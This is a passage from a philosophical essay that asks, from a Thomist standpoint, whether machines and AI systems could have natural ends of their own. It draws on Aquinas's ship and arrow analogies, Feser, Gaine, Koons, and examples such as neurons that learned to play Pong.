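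The robot around the capsule is a better candidate for having a good of its own, because it has to keep itself working for centuries. Suppose the sleeper dies in 2200 and the robot continues to find fuel and avoid floods for another two hundred years. Its aims came from the sleeper, but they no longer help anyone. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett replies to a critic, Bennett, who held that what an organism has in mind does not depend on how it evolved. If the same is true of machines, the fact that the sleeper gave the robot its aims does not show that they are still only hers.

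A Thomist could say that the robot is now like Tarzan's forgotten hammock. Nobody is using it, so its behaviour only looks like an effort to survive. This verdict is consistent, but it is harder to accept about a machine that repairs itself and forms alliances than about a pile of vines. If the robot also made and replaced its own parts, someone who explains an organism's good by how its parts maintain one another would say that the robot had acquired a good of its own. The Thomist would still deny this, arguing that the robot is an arrangement of many substances and not a single thing that fuel could be good for.

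## Aquinas's self-building ship and ends given by a maker

Dennett's robot got its aims from a sleeper, but Thomists can't call an end imposed just because a maker gave it, since they believe that God gave a vine its ends. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, Aquinas describes how a maker might give a thing an end of its own.

### The ship and the arrow

Aristotle argues that nature can act for ends without deliberating, since skilled people often don't deliberate either. Aquinas observes that a practised writer does not think about how to form each letter, and that a harpist who deliberated over every chord would look like a beginner. He says that nature differs from art only in that nature works from inside a thing and art works from outside it. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature. He concludes that nature is a divine art that God has placed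 in things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship.

Aquinas's other comparison, between natural bodies and an arrow, is less helpful to a Thomist. It comes from the Fifth Way, the last of his five arguments for God's existence in the *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that because natural bodies without knowledge nearly always act in the same way, and to good effect, they must act for an end rather than by luck. But he adds that a thing without knowledge cannot tend towards an end unless someone with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.

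An arrow is a poor example of a thing with ends of its own, because nothing in wood and iron tends towards a target. Once the force of the shot is spent, the arrow falls like any other heavy object. If God directs a vine as an archer directs an arrow, then growing towards the light seems to be God's end rather than the vine's, just as the purpose of Tarzan's hammock is Tarzan's.

Aquinas himself notes this difference when he returns to the arrow later in the *Summa*, in his discussion of how God governs the world. He says that creatures receive their nature from God, whereas what people impress on natural things beyond that nature is a kind of violence. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* takes it to be one of his basic convictions that every created cause receives its own way of acting from God, who then works through it.

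The distinction between natural and imposed ends must therefore depend on how the maker directs the thing. An end is natural if the maker gives it to a thing by making it the kind of thing it is, and imposed if the maker directs a thing that already has a nature to something further. Showing that a machine's ends come from its makers is not enough to show that they are imposed, because on this view a vine's ends also come from its maker.

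### Whether God is an artificer

Feser sharply distinguishes God's creating from human making. In a 2016 paper on Searle, which Gaine quotes, he denies that natural objects are a kind of artefact and infers that God is not related to them as an artificer. He is arguing against William Paley, an English clergyman who compared organisms to a watch in *Natural Theology* (1802) and inferred that they too had a designer. Feser thinks this comparison treats organisms as machines, with accidental forms and purposes imposed from outside. God creates things together with their natures, whereas a watchmaker only rearranges metal that already has its own. The watchmaker relies on the elasticity of the steel spring but did not give steel that property.

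Simon Francis Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Blackfriars in Oxford, replies that Aquinas never denied that God is an artificer. The Letter to the Hebrews calls God the artificer of a heavenly city, and Aquinas says that God stands to creatures as an artificer to artefacts. He also calls all natural things "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself". According to Gaine, Aquinas compared God to an artificer, who knows what he is making and chooses to make it, in order to oppose the view that God creates by natural necessity, as a fire gives off heat.

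Gaine stresses that this is an analogy. Human craftsmen need materials, while God creates from nothing. A woodcutter may use an axe he didn't make, while God gives things their forms, keeps them in existence and moves them to act. Gaine concludes that God is a true artificer who can give both substantial and accidental forms, and both natural and imposed ends. He doesn't think this leads back to Paley, because we can infer a human maker from a watch's imposed ends and a divine maker from a vine's natural ends without treating the vine as a watch.

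Gaine seems to be right about Aquinas. The ship passage, which he does not cite, also supports him, since it describes nature as a divine art. But Gaine and Feser disagree mainly about a word. Both believe that God gives natural things substantial forms, and Gaine suggests that Feser may only need to clarify his conclusion.

The choice of word affects what one says about engineers. Feser's wording suggests that no artificer could give anything a natural end. If Gaine is right, a thing can be made with skill and on purpose and still have ends of its own. Human engineers then fail to give natural ends because what they can give is limited, not because they are artificers.

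Aquinas describes those limits in his preface to Aristotle's *Politics*, in a passage McInerny quotes in *A First Glance at St. Thomas Aquinas*. He explains that art imitates nature because the human intellect derives from the divine intellect and resembles it. He adds that people can study nature's works and use them in their own, but cannot accomplish them. Any apparent conflict with what he says about bread is resolved if the baker uses fire to do what skill alone could not.

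### Koons on what a designer explains

Koons distinguishes what it is for a thing to have a purpose from how it came to have that purpose, two questions that the arrow example conflates.

For a dishwasher, the answers are the same, since anyone who knows that it is for washing dishes already knows that somebody meant it to be. Koons thinks natural ends are different. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, and he holds that having such a power already means being directed towards a result, regardless of anybody's intentions. He therefore sees no contradiction in saying that a thing has a purpose of its own but no designer.

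Koons reads the Fifth Way as an inference to the best explanation. There may be as many as 10^80 fundamental particles, but they fall into a few dozen kinds, and all the particles of a kind have the same mathematically precise powers. Koons asks how unintelligent things could have such consistent powers unless a creator gave them. A physicist might answer that electrons are alike because they are all disturbances in a single electron field. Koons could then ask why the field has the powers it has, and it is hard to say whether the best answer is a creator or whether there is no further explanation.

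The argument about machines does not depend on the answer. An atheist who accepts that vines have powers of their own could also accept that vines, unlike computers, have natural ends.

Koons has another reason to separate a thing's purpose from its origin. He argues against the theory that natural selection creates biological functions, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Alexander Pruss. On a duplicate of Earth, friendly aliens take each organism at the moment of its death to its own universe, where it lives forever and has as many descendants as possible. Every organism then reproduces equally well, so selection cannot operate, and the theory implies that no eye or heart on the duplicate Earth has a function. But life on the duplicate Earth goes on exactly as it does here. Koons finds it absurd that events in another universe could determine whether a heart on the duplicate Earth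 is for pumping blood.

If this is a good objection, Koons can't say that a heart's function consists in God's intending it to pump, because that too would make the function depend on something outside the heart. He has to say that the function consists in the heart's powers and that God explains why the heart has them. He seems to accept this, since he writes that merely possessing causal powers is enough for teleology.

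A defender of machines can use the same separation. Engineers' intentions explain why a robot vacuum cleaner can find its dock, but the ability now belongs to the hardware and would remain if all the engineers died. Koons would answer that ends belong to whatever has the fundamental powers. He credits whole organisms with powers that are more than a "conglomeration" of the powers of their particles. If finding the dock is only the combined effect of what the motors, battery and sensors do, the robot has no such power and therefore no end.

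### What a shipbuilder would have to give the timber

Suppose a shipbuilder fits each plank with magnets and latches that can join it to its neighbours in only one way. Workers tip the planks into the harbour, the waves knock them together, and a few days later they have formed a watertight hull. Nobody guided the planks, but the shipbuilder gave them everything they needed to take the form of a ship. This is a more purposeful version of the robots that attach other robots.

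Aquinas reports that some ancient philosophers thought natural things are arranged as they are because of their materials, as if a wall had stones at the bottom and timber at the top because stones are heavy and timber is light. He agrees that the materials have to be suitable. But the stones of a house are at the bottom because a house has to stand up and shelter people, and a saw is made of iron because it has to cut. The end explains the choice and arrangement of the materials. Likewise, the magnets in the harbour are where they are because the shipyard wanted a hull.

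This does not yet distinguish the planks from Aquinas's own timbers, whose power also reflects what their shipbuilder wanted. His definition of nature separates them more clearly. He defines a nature as a principle of motion and rest that is in a thing "primarily and per se and not per accidens". An animal, he explains, falls because of the heavy element in it, not because it is an animal. Similarly, the planks come together because they have magnets on them, not because they are wood, and the same magnets would behave the same way on a refrigerator door. The harbour planks only resemble the timber Aquinas imagined, which tended to become a ship as an acorn tends to become an oak.

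A critic may say that the molecules in an acorn would also behave the same way elsewhere. The Thomist then has to rely on the claim that the acorn is one substance and the planks are many.

A tree would be a better match for Aquinas's self-building ship. Suppose biologists altered a willow's genes so that it grew a hollow, watertight trunk with a pointed bow. A cutting from this willow would grow into another hull, whereas Antiphon's buried bed would send up a shoot of ordinary wood. The shape would therefore be natural to the tree by Aristotle's test, and the biologists would have given living timber the power to form itself into something very like a ship. Most Thomists would probably compare the biologists to dog breeders and say that they had altered a substance or produced a new variety of one.

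A distinction in Aquinas suggests that carrying passengers would not be one of the willow's natural ends. The coming-to-be of a human being has the human form as its end, but that form is not the end of the human being, who uses it to act for further ends. In the same way, the willow's growth would naturally end in a hull-shaped trunk, but the tree would live by taking in water and light, as other willows do. Carrying passengers would still be something people used it for.

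Even if a machine built itself by nature, the job its makers had in mind would not thereby become its own end. The same is true of a neural network whose weights start out random and become organised through training. In both cases, one would still have to show that the finished thing acts for an end of its own.

Aquinas says that error is possible only where there is an end to miss, and that a grammarian can write incorrectly only because grammar aims at correct writing. If a worker fits the magnets the wrong way round, the planks push one another apart. The shipyard has made a mistake, while the planks are doing what such planks do. But if a willow seedling withers in a dark cupboard, Thomists would say that something has gone wrong for the willow.

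Feser (2026) relies on the same idea when he says that immaturity or brain damage can block the abilities that flow from intelligence. On his view, a baby who cannot yet reason already has the nature that reasoning would come from. A plank without magnets has no blocked tendency to become a ship. But this test is easier to apply once we know which things have natures. An engineer who thinks a flat battery blocks a robot's ability to walk will not see why the robot is more like the plank than the baby.

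A human maker seems to have two ways to give something an inner principle. He could alter a living thing, or he could cause materials to stop being what they were and become something new. Both rely on powers that nature already has. On the Thomist view, this wouldn't usurp God's role, because God works through created causes, including parents and bakers.

He would, however, say that the product was no longer a machine. He uses "machine" to mean an arrangement of things that keep their own natures, which excludes anything with an inner principle of its own. The claim that no machine has natural ends is therefore mostly about what Thomists would call a machine, and does little to predict what a company might one day build.

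### Cavallin's question and computers made like bread

Some Christian writers have asked what a human maker could create. Clemens Cavallin, a professor at NLA University College in Norway, thinks that autonomous AI agents challenge any humanism that gives human beings a unique place. In *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Humanism* (2025), he says that Christians need to rethink what it means to be created and to create. He asks whether the idea of an artificial person is reasonable or a serious mistake.

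*Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture*, an essay in The European Conservative, draws on Thomist ideas about art and is more open to artificial substances than Feser's usual remarks about computers. It starts from the Roman philosopher Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, so an artificial person would first have to be a substance. The essay contrasts a house, which tends to fall back into its materials, with Aquinas's loaf of bread. It concludes that people could make an AI system into a substance if its structure came from the natural processes of its parts, helped by something like heat. It suggests organic and quantum computers as possible cases.

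Feser could accept the principle, since he allows that the replicants in *Blade Runner* might be substances. The examples are more doubtful. Many quantum computers use circuits that superconduct, or carry current without resistance, when cold enough. Cooling changes the material, as baking changes dough, and Koons lists superconductors among the materials whose behaviour no model of their particles could explain, even in principle. That claim is controversial, because the proofs he has in mind seem to concern idealised systems of infinite size, and a large finite piece of metal can behave almost identically. Even if he is right, the new substance would be the superconducting metal, and the computer would still be a pattern that engineers had made in it, like the pattern of regions in a silicon chip.

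Organic computers come closer to having natural ends. Brett Kagan and colleagues reported in *In Vitro Neurons Learn and Exhibit Sentience When Embodied in a Simulated Game-World* (2022) that human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes got better at the video game *Pong*. The neurons were alive and naturally formed connections with one another, but they had no natural tendency to play *Pong*, and the researchers had to feed them and keep them connected to the electrodes. That makes the device look like a hammock of living vines. If the cells ever grew into a single organism that maintained itself, a Thomist would have to reconsider, but would then classify it as a new kind of animal rather than a thinking computer.

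The essay makes a stronger claim about machines that are not substances. Aquinas held that a sheep flees from a wolf because it has an *estimative power*, an instinctive ability to recognise danger without any concept of a wolf. The essay says that this level of cognition "seems feasible for an advanced artefact such as AI". It says only that an AI formed the way bread is would be a step towards personhood, even without real concepts.

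If the comparison with the sheep means only that a machine could sort wolves from sheepdogs and move away from the wolves, it is plainly true. But Aquinas counts the sheep's recognition as an act of the sheep, which remains in the animal and guides it towards its own safety. On his principles, an artefact that was not a single being could not recognise danger in that sense, and it is unclear what would be in danger. The essay requires a computer to be a single being before it can take the step towards personhood, and it would have done better to require the same for the sheep's kind of cognition.
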